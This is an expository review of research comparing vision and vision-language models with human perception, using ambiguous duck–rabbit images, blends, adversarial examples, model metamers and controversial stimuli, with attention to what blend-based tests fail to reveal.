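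The reversals aren't surprising, because the researchers selected pictures that GPT-5-nano recognised as a duck at one angle and a rabbit at another. A competent model should switch somewhere in between. Takatsuki and colleagues point out that people's readings also reverse with rotation, as Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues found in 2016. But nobody showed people the 50 new pictures, so we don't know whether the models switch at the same angle as people. In *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, people and ImageNet classifiers both switched from duck to rabbit, but at different points.

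Drawing a red circle on the duck-rabbit picture also changed the models' answers. A circle near the rabbit's mouth made "rabbit" more likely, and one near the duck's beak made "duck" more likely. In Hsu and Chen's eye-tracking study, people looked at roughly the same areas when they reported the corresponding animal. All five LLaVA models responded to the circle this way, but only two of the four other models clearly did. The LLaVA models may do so because they share a CLIP encoder, which earlier work found responds to red circles.

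### One animal or two?

Takatsuki and colleagues tested whether the models would name both animals. They used beam search, which follows several probable continuations of an answer at once, in this case eight. They then calculated what share of the continuations' combined probability belonged to those that named more than one animal. For new pictures turned to the switching point, the share was 12 per cent in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0 to 3 per cent in the other four models. For pictures of two separate animals, it was at least 98 per cent in all five, so the singular "I see a" didn't stop the models from naming two.

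People also tend to name only one thing in an ambiguous image. Gruber and colleagues' participants rarely named both photographs in an even pixel average, but they saw each image only briefly. Someone who looks at a duck–rabbit for longer may see it alternate and could then list both animals. Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't capture this alternation, because the models encode each picture only once.

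One possible reason the models name a single animal is that they treat the picture as a single object. When the researchers asked the models how many objects the ambiguous pictures contained, all five gave "1" a probability of about 0.9 or higher. For pictures of two separate animals, they gave "2" a similarly high probability.

A picture in which a raven and a bear share an outline produced more varied answers:

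| Model | Probability of "1" object | Share naming several animals |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.18 | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.35 | 43% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 45% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.84 | 0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0% |

Comparing five models on one picture can't establish a cause, so the researchers also intervened inside the models. They copied the representation of one patch from a picture of two animals into the same place while the model processed an ambiguous picture. A few patches made the model both more likely to answer "2" than "1" and more likely to continue with "and" than to end the sentence. This is good evidence that counting and naming share part of their mechanism. But in Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B, some patches affected "and" without affecting the count, so something else must also contribute to naming.

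### Does a verbal cue change what the model takes from the picture?

Takatsuki and colleagues added cues to the question, such as "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter". Both cues made the answer "rabbit" more likely, and the Easter effect matches an older study of people by Brugger and Brugger. First-letter cues generally worked better than cues about meaning.

The cues had little effect unless the picture partly supported them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, first-letter cues raised the probability of the suggested animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 for ambiguous pictures, but only to between 0.03 and 0.05 for pictures of only the other animal. Given a picture of only a rabbit and the letter "d", the model shifted towards "deer", "dog" and "donkey" rather than "duck".

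These results don't show that the cue changes how the model processes the picture. "It starts with 'r'" rules out "duck" as an answer, so even a person who saw a duck would have a reason to say "rabbit". "It's not Easter" also failed to reverse the effect of "It's Easter", which suggests the model may be responding partly to the word "Easter" itself.

The researchers looked inside the models by applying the final step, which turns representations into word probabilities, to the image patches at earlier layers. "Bird" was more probable at some patches and "rabbit" at others. Setting the patches for one animal to zero almost eliminated that animal from the answer, so the model relies on them. When the researchers turned the picture or moved the red circle, the balance between bird and rabbit patches changed roughly in step with the answer.

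The researchers tested whether a verbal cue works by directing the model's attention to different patches of the image. In a language model, each token collects information from other tokens through attention, and a list of numbers called a query determines which tokens it draws on most. The researchers took a run with a useful cue and replaced its queries with those from a run with the useless cue "It starts with 'x'". If the useful cue had worked by redirecting attention to the ears or the beak, this should have removed most of its effect, but it removed only about 3 per cent.

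So the cue affected the choice of word much more than it affected the information the model extracted from the picture. An identification curve can therefore shift with the prompt even when the visual evidence stays almost the same, and researchers who compare models with people need to give both the same instructions.

### Why an earlier study found differences from people

Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024) came to a less favourable conclusion in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*. They tested twelve models on 29 bistable images, including the duck–rabbit and a vase whose outline forms two faces. For each image, they calculated the probability that each model assigned to the two possible descriptions.

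Most models strongly preferred one reading of an ambiguous image. Changing the brightness or colour made little difference, but rotating the image or rewording the prompt made more. Some models trained on the same images and captions but built on different language models had almost opposite preferences. Most models kept similar preferences even when the researchers tinted images so heavily that only a single colour remained, so those preferences must have come largely from the descriptions. Researchers using blends could measure this preference on a blank image and subtract it from the log-odds for each blend.

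The comparison with people that covered the most images was the weakest, because it relied on only three students, who reported which reading they saw first. A better comparison used eight versions of the vase that Takashima and colleagues had shown to 70 people. People favoured the faces in two versions and the vase in two others. The models favoured the faces in the same two versions as people and in two more, but they did not favour the vase in either version where people did.

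Panagopoulou and colleagues compared the readings that models and people prefer by default, while Takatsuki and colleagues examined what makes a model change its reading. Their results are compatible, because rotating an image can shift a model's reading in the same direction as people's even if the model started with a different preference. Both studies found that rotation and wording matter.

### Has the model seen the picture before?

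The new pictures are important because a model's training data may have included the duck–rabbit with a caption. None of the models that Takatsuki and colleagues tested identified the drawing as an illusion when asked to describe it, but they could still have learned to associate it with ducks.

Sun and colleagues' results show that famous images can be misleading tests of a model. They altered 27 classic illusions, such as two equal circles that look unequal because of the circles around them, so that the objects really did differ. GPT-5 answered 91.7 per cent of the questions about the originals correctly but only 4.5 per cent of those about the altered versions, for which it often gave the answer that fitted the original.

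Memory is only part of the explanation. When the researchers removed the patterns that cause the illusions, GPT-5's accuracy still fell from 96.6 per cent on images with the original sizes, lengths or colours to 52.2 per cent on altered ones, so it evidently had trouble detecting the differences. The fall was about twice as large with the illusion present, which suggests that memory made the problem worse. In the Qwen models, the illusion patterns made the fall smaller, so the researchers attribute these models' errors mainly to poor visual processing.

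Newly made blends are much less likely to appear in the training data, although their endpoints might. No published study seems to have given blended or morphed images to the leading commercial models of 2026, but some have tested such models on related tasks. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 choose between pairs of images, and *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested visual grouping in 30 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) checked whether Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised the stimuli, and the same check would be useful for blends.

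The closest match to a human experiment is *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). Nineteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, received the same four practice images as people and then judged 198 portraits one at a time. Their confidence was a poor predictor of their accuracy. About a quarter of their verdicts changed when the researchers used different practice images. If verdicts on blends are equally unstable, researchers will need to average over several sets of practice images to locate the blend at which a model's verdict switches.

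### A perceptual space from a model's ratings

Researchers can also ask a model how alike two pictures are and reconstruct a similarity structure from the answers, as psychologists do with people. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, using 360 photographs of rocks, twelve from each of 30 geological types. Several models, including GPT-4o, rated all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. Multidimensional scaling then placed the rocks in an eight-dimensional space for each model.

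After rotating and stretching GPT-4o's space to fit people's, the researchers found correlations of 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size. The correlation for red versus green was only 0.32, but it rose to 0.80 when they started from a ten-dimensional space. GPT-4o's ratings evidently contained the colour information, even though eight dimensions didn't capture it well.

They then tested whether these spaces could predict how people classify rocks. In an earlier experiment, participants had learned to sort 120 rocks into ten categories. The researchers put the distances from each space into Nosofsky's exemplar model, with c, γ and a guessing rate as the only adjustable parameters. The table shows how much of the variation in people's answers each space explained:

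| Source of the space | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's ratings | 89.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout's ratings | 86.0% |
| People's ratings | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B's ratings | 75.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B's ratings | 74.4% |
| Distances in a CLIP encoder | 72.9% |
| Distances in ResNet-50 | 55.0% |

Sanders and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's similarity ratings are a less noisy version of people's. This is plausible, since most pairs had only one or two human ratings. When they added five dimensions that people had rated separately and let the model weight each dimension, the gap almost disappeared (92.8 per cent for GPT-4o and 92.1 per cent for people).

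Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o already knew some of the geological categories the participants had learned. If it recognised two rocks as obsidian and therefore rated them as more alike, its similarity space would help predict the answers of people who had learned what obsidian looks like. Removing pairs of rocks that GPT-4o can name correctly would show how much this matters.

Even a perfect match between ratings wouldn't mean that the internal distances matched. As with logits, later layers can compensate for a dimension that an earlier layer stretches, so the same ratings can come from different distances. A model also processes both pictures together when it rates a pair, so it can make comparisons that distances between separately encoded pictures don't reflect. In text-only models, Cacioli found that internal distances and answers don't always match.

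Researchers can't inspect GPT-4o's layers, but they can inspect those of Qwen and Llama 4, so they could compare these two models' similarity ratings directly with the distances between images in their layers. A series of blends would make this a stricter test. If a model rates neighbouring blends as less similar when they fall on opposite sides of its category boundary, its layers may represent them as further apart, or it may have named both pictures and given a lower rating because the names differ. Measuring the distances would help to tell these explanations apart.

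## Which errors of large models does the test miss?

A model could match people's answers and similarity ratings on every blend in a series from a cat to a ship and still label a patch of coloured noise "cat". The test wouldn't reveal this error because none of the blends looks like noise. More generally, such a series lies on a line between two categories that people can name, and agreement along this line doesn't determine what the model does with other images. If some of the model's errors depend on patterns that vary off the line and that people can't name, the test will miss them.

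### One line among 3,072 dimensions

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and changing the mixing coefficient moves that point along a single line. H-Mix covers all 45 pairs of the ten categories, with 46 blends per pair. ImageNet's 1,000 categories give 499,500 pairs, so the same coverage would take about 23 million blends, all of which would still be averages of two photographs.

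Even a very simple classifier can change greatly without changing its answers to such blends. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by a weight and adds the results to get a score for "cat" over "ship". Keeping the score of one blend fixed removes at most one dimension from the possible changes to the weights, so the 2,070 blends in H-Mix leave at least 1,002. We could change the weights by any amount in those dimensions, and the classifier would still give the same answers to every blend.

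Small changes to an image in the untested directions can greatly change the model's score. Suppose the pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Moving each of the 3,072 pixel values by 0.02, about five brightness levels out of 255, in whichever direction favours "cat" raises the score by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 6.1, which multiplies the odds of "cat" by more than 400. If each value moved up or down at random instead, the score would typically change by only about 0.1, so adding random noise to the blends wouldn't reveal this sensitivity.

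Agreement on thousands of blends is evidence about other images, but mainly about similar ones. *Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes a hypothetical network that must distinguish pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so the network could succeed by detecting traces of the camera.

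Blending might not catch this network. An average that is 70 per cent pet cat and 30 per cent tiger also contains 70 per cent of the phone's traces, so the network could switch from "pet" to "wild animal" where people do, even though it ignores the animals. The test can miss a network's reliance on a feature that people don't use, even when that feature varies along the line.

### When 3 per cent becomes the whole answer

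The scoring can hide errors on the blends themselves. Suppose a classifier gives an image a probability of 0.02 for rabbit, 0.01 for duck and 0.97 for everything else. The calculation in *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* keeps only the two animals and rescales them:

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.01) = 0.67

The classifier now appears to give rabbit 67 per cent. If 67 per cent of people also answer "rabbit", the classifier appears to match them perfectly. A second classifier that gives 0.67 to rabbit and 0.33 to duck gets the same score.

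If the missing 0.97 is all on "hamster", the classifier has labelled the image as a third animal with high confidence. If it is spread evenly over the 998 other categories, each gets less than 0.001, and the classifier is uncertain what the image shows.

Researchers can detect this problem without a new experiment by reporting the total probability of the two animals (0.03 for the first classifier and 1.00 for the second) next to the rescaled value.

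### Patterns that predict the label but that people can't see

The camera example is hypothetical, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that ordinary photographs contain useful patterns that people don't notice. The researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph slightly, until a trained classifier gave it a chosen wrong label. A photograph of a cat might get the label "ship", although people would still see a cat. An image altered to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. The researchers then trained new networks on these images alone, treating the wrong labels as correct.

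A network trained on slightly altered photographs, each with a wrong label chosen at random, classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly. A network trained on the original photographs and labels got 95.3 per cent, and guessing would get 10. The visible animals and objects in the first network's training set didn't match their labels, so it must have learned mostly from the alterations.

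A small part of the 63.3 per cent could have come from visible features, because the alterations might have made the label "cat" slightly more common for images that look a little like cats. The second version of the experiment rules this out, because the researchers always replaced each category with the same wrong one, such as "cat" with "ship". A network that relied on visible features would learn to call cats ships and would fail on ordinary photographs, but the network still classified 43.7 per cent of them correctly.

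Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. They define a feature f as any number computed from an image, scaled to average 0 with a variance of 1. If y is +1 for a ship and −1 for a cat, the feature is useful when the average of y·f is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an adversary changes each image, within a fixed limit, to lower y·f as much as possible. A pattern with an average of 0.3 is useful, but if small changes to the pixels can lower y·f by 0.5, the average falls to −0.2 and the pattern points to the wrong category on average.

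These results give us reason to doubt explanations of a model in human words. Ilyas and colleagues argue that an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as the model relies on non-robust features. For example, "It detects cats" may correctly describe most of the model's answers but leave out part of how it reaches them.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues, more optimistically, that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with features people recognise. Others are artefacts of the dataset, like the camera traces. If most belong to the first group, the word "cat" may be less misleading than the experiment suggests.

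Not every adversarial example depends on a useful pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that do from "adversarial bugs", which seem to be flaws specific to one set of weights. A bug doesn't correspond to any pattern in the photographs, so there may be nothing for people to learn to see.

### Noise that a network can't distinguish from a photograph

Such blind spots are easier to find by looking for images that a network treats alike. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They used model metamers, which are different images or sounds that produce nearly the same activity at some layer of a network. To make one, they started with random noise and changed it step by step until it produced nearly the same activity as a natural photograph. Each layer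 in these networks depends only on the ones before it, so the later layers and the final answer matched too.

If people and the network ignore the same differences, people should recognise the metamer of a cat as a cat. The researchers tested ten vision networks in two experiments, with 22 and 21 participants. Each participant chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time.

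Metamers made from early layers still resembled the photographs, and people usually recognised them. For metamers made from the latest layers of all ten networks, people's accuracy was close to chance. Many of these metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern, so the images matched no category that people could agree on. The networks still gave them the same labels as the original photographs.

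Two auditory networks gave a similar result. Twenty people tried to identify which of 793 words was in each metamer of recorded speech, and they did much worse when the metamers were generated from late layers.

One unrecognisable match is enough to show that the network ignores differences that matter to people, even though the search method may have contributed to the noise. A search that starts from noise might stop at the first match, even if more natural matches exist. Feather and colleagues tried other search methods, and encouraging smoother images made the metamers easier to recognise, but they remained much harder to recognise than photographs. An unrecognisable match doesn't show how often such images would turn up in ordinary use, and a camera is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

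A bias towards texture doesn't seem to be what makes the metamers hard to recognise, though it may explain why ImageNet classifiers switched early from duck to rabbit. Feather and colleagues tested networks that had been trained on pictures with altered textures so that they would rely more on shape, and the metamers of these networks were just as hard to recognise. Adversarial training helped more. It adds adversarial examples, such as a slightly altered picture of a cat, to the training set with their original labels. People recognised the metamers of networks trained this way significantly more often, but still less often than natural images.

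Other networks usually failed to recognise the late metamers too. Across 219 layers from many vision networks, the metamers people recognised best were also the ones other networks recognised best. Much of the difference between a network and people therefore seems specific to that network. Individual people might have such peculiarities too, but nobody can make the equivalent images for a human brain, because that would require access to its detailed activity.

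Combining networks removes some of the peculiarities. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matched images to several networks at once. Groups of convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image for local patterns, could produce natural-looking and recognisable metamers even for late layers. Groups of transformers produced metamers that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable. Groups of adversarially trained transformers produced images that looked natural but scored low on recognisability.

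### Images on which two models disagree

Metamers test one network at a time. Golan and colleagues compared networks by making "controversial stimuli", such as an image that network A labels 7 and network B labels 3. People can't agree with both, so every such image counts against at least one network. The researchers started from noise and changed the pixels to increase the smallest of four numbers:

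min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

Suppose A gives 0.95 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, while B gives 0.80 to 3 and 0.10 to 7. The four numbers are 0.95, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, and the score is the smallest of them, 0.80. The researchers counted a stimulus as controversial enough if it scored at least 0.75.

They applied this to nine networks trained on MNIST digits and seven trained on CIFAR-10. In the digit experiment, 30 people judged 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 60 people judged controversial images and ordinary photographs, and each half of the group saw a separate set of images. Participants rated how likely each category was to be present, from 0 to 100 per cent. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so a participant could give every category zero. The researchers also replaced each network's softmax with a separate probability for each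 category, so a network could give a high probability to several categories or to none.

Images on which two conventional classifiers were made to disagree usually looked meaningless to people. One network would confidently classify an image as a 7 and the other as a 3, when people saw neither. The networks could have reported no digit at all, so these errors didn't come from a softmax forcing them to choose one.

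The models that best predicted people's ratings had learned what images of each category look like, either in addition to learning how to tell the categories apart or instead of it. None of them predicted a participant's ratings as well as the other participants' ratings did. The ranking changed on ordinary photographs alone, where a conventional VGG-16 classifier did best on CIFAR-10. A researcher who had compared the models only on ordinary photographs would therefore have picked the wrong one as the most human-like overall. Comparing models only on blends could lead to the same mistake.

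The method also works for text. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues considered nine language models and generated sentence pairs where two of the models disagreed about which sentence was more likely.

### Can people guess what the machine saw?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, questioned whether such images are meaningless to people. They took 48 abstract patterns that the classifier AlexNet labelled as familiar objects, such as a round golden blob labelled as a bagel. Two hundred people saw each pattern with AlexNet's label and a random label from another pattern, and guessed which one was AlexNet's. They were right 74 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of participants did better than chance.

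The researchers then made the task harder and tried other kinds of images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, recalculated the average agreement for each experiment:

| Task | Agreement with the machine | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract pattern, machine's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern, machine's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
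| Abstract pattern, guess the machine's label from 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Abstract pattern, "What is this?" with 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static, match one of eight images to a label | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, guess the machine's wrong answer | 16% | 11% |

Zhou and Firestone reported that, in the tasks with 48 labels, about nine in ten participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. That is correct, but a participant could qualify by matching the machine on only two of 48 patterns. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that this method would count about 45 per cent of blindfolded participants as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 real participants matched it on even half of the patterns.

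Agreement also varied between patterns. A few looked like the object, such as one that AlexNet classified as a chain-link fence. For 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was at or below chance.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were ruling out labels by colour or rough shape. They tested this with ten of the patterns and four labels for each. People chose the machine's label 49.8 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random, but 28.5 per cent when the alternatives shared a visible feature with the pattern, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. For an orange curve that the machine called a volcano, for example, the alternatives included "lighter" and "table lamp". The machine had chosen its label with over 99 per cent confidence from 1,000 categories, including all of these alternatives.

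In one experiment, people saw new images that looked like static and couldn't match any of them to the network's label better than chance. Another experiment used 20 images on which ten networks mostly agreed. Two networks gave the same label more than 90 per cent of the time, but a network and a person did so only about 10 per cent of the time when the alternative labels were plausible. Agreement between networks is therefore poor evidence that a person would agree with them.

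These experiments weaken Zhou and Firestone's result, though it still shows that some images that looked meaningless contain features people can connect to the machine's label. But their two-label task, which resembles the duck–rabbit test, made people and the machine look far more alike than the 48-label task did with the same images.

Some alterations also sway people who aren't asked to guess what a machine saw. Dujmović and colleagues describe an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), who flashed altered photographs for around 70 milliseconds. A photograph of a cat altered to make networks answer "dog" made people slightly more likely to answer "dog" too, but their accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent. Wei and colleagues report that Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) also found alterations that influence both networks and people. In a 2024 study led by Guy Gaziv, alterations made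 with standard networks didn't affect people, but small alterations made with networks trained to resist attacks strongly disrupted their answers.

The last result fits Feather and colleagues' finding that adversarial training also made metamers more recognisable. Human vision and a network's vision overlap on images other than the usual photographs, and training can increase this overlap, but a blend test can't measure how large it is.

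### Do larger models make fewer of these errors?

Five of the ten vision networks in Feather and colleagues' main experiments were trained on datasets larger than the standard ImageNet dataset. People recognised metamers from these networks' late layers at close to chance, as they did for the other five. Training on larger datasets makes networks better at recognising unusual pictures, such as line drawings and silhouettes. But across 26 networks, performance on such pictures did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the metamers were (−0.16 on one benchmark and −0.17 on another).

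These networks are smaller and older than the multimodal models of 2026, and they only classify or encode images. The newer work on metamers compares model designs rather than sizes. No published study seems to have made metamers or controversial images for the leading commercial models, so it is still unknown whether these errors become rarer with scale.

Either outcome is plausible. A larger and more varied collection of images can break accidental links between a pattern and a label. For example, if it includes enough professional photos of cats and enough tourists' phone photos of tigers, camera traces no longer help a model tell the two animals apart. A model that has to describe a scene in words also needs more information about it than a classifier that names one object.

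A larger set of training pictures makes faint patterns easier to learn. Among 10,000 pictures, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.01 between an irrelevant pattern and a label, so a real correlation of 0.01 is hard to detect. Among 100 million pictures, chance correlations shrink to about 0.0001, and a real one of 0.01 is easy to detect. Training that rewards only correct answers encourages a larger model to use such a pattern.

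Large models also make errors that people can easily describe but that blends wouldn't reveal. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 gave the standard answer to altered versions of famous illusions. A series of blends from a cat to a ship can't test for this error.

### Could people learn the missing categories?

If a model uses a useful category that people have no word for, people could learn the category. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing words for such concepts so that people and machines can refer to them. As a demonstration, they taught a language model new words that control the length and variety of its answers. This shows that people can add words to a model's vocabulary, but people already had the concepts of length and variety.

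Chess provides a better example of people learning from a model. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in its representations that human games didn't explain well. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind. Four players are too few to show how widely this would work, and some of the improvement may have come from practice.

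The patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' photographs are often too faint for people to see. A program could amplify them, but people might still be unable to connect them with a category. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether we would use these features in our own categories even if we could recognise them. For example, a trace of the camera predicts "pet", but nobody would accept it as part of what makes an animal a pet.

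Learning is also pointless when the error comes from a flaw specific to one network. A person who memorised which noise patterns a particular classifier labels as cats would learn about that classifier rather than about cats, and might have to memorise new patterns after the next round of training.

If people can learn a new category, researchers can blend examples of it with examples of existing categories. Adding an eleventh category to CIFAR-10 would increase the number of pairs from 45 to 55. Researchers could then check whether people who learned the category draw its boundaries where the model does, which would be a good test of whether they and the model have learned the same concept.

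### Ways to widen the test

The easiest improvement is to let people answer "neither" and to count the probability that a classifier assigns to categories other than the two endpoints. This would show that the classifier assigns only 3 per cent to ducks and rabbits, but not which categories receive the rest. Training a model on images that belong to no category doesn't fully solve the problem. A digit network trained this way in Golan and colleagues' study still assigned digits with high confidence to patterns that people couldn't recognise.

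Free description would show what people and models see instead. Even a longer list of answers helps. Wei and colleagues' participants could choose any of the ten digits, and for about a fifth of the generated images, more than 20 per cent of answers named a digit other than the two intended. A choice between two digits would have hidden those answers. Free description still requires a word for what one sees, and it can't reveal a model's response to noise unless the test includes noise.

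To find errors away from the line, researchers need to use the model to help choose the images. Metamers can reveal differences that people notice but that don't affect a model, and adversarial examples can reveal differences that affect a model but not people. Controversial stimuli can show which of two models is closer to people. None of these methods estimates how common an error is, because each searches for failures. A failed search doesn't prove that a model is safe, because it may have missed an image that would reveal an error.

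Researchers could combine this approach with blends by altering each blend slightly to favour "cat", then measuring the identification curve again with people and the model. If the model's curve had a steepness of k = 15.4, as in the duck–rabbit example, and the alteration added 6.1 to the model's score, as in the simple classifier, the model's switching point would move by 6.1 / 15.4 = 0.40, or 40% of the series. If people's switching point stayed where it was, the experiment would reveal a large disagreement that the original blends did not show.

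These searches usually need access to a model's parameters, which companies often keep secret. In their digit experiment, Golan and colleagues used the networks' outputs to estimate how to change each image, but this takes many queries. One search they describe took 373 steps, and testing each of a digit's 784 pixels separately at every step would take nearly 300,000 queries to each model. With a commercial model and a large photograph, it would be more practical to search an existing collection for pictures on which two models disagree, which they also suggest.

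*MAME* uses people's perceptual feedback to guide its search for metamers. This could help researchers focus on differences that people find obvious rather than ones that nobody notices.

Similarity judgements could detect groupings that people can see but can't name. A participant might notice that an odd blend resembles three other odd blends and not a fourth, without having a word for what the similar ones share. If a model groups them differently, comparing its groupings with the participant's will show the disagreement. The comparison can also expose a feature that people can't see, if they say that an altered cat looks identical to the original but the model's late layers place the two far apart. Neither case requires labels.

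Which errors the test misses also depends on the choice of stimuli. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that standard and adversarially trained auditory models predicted people's brain responses to natural sounds almost equally well. To tell the models apart, the researchers had to synthesise sounds for which the models' predictions differed. Two models could likewise get the same high score on similarity ratings of ordinary photographs or simple blends, even if one of them also classifies static as speech or visual noise as a cat.
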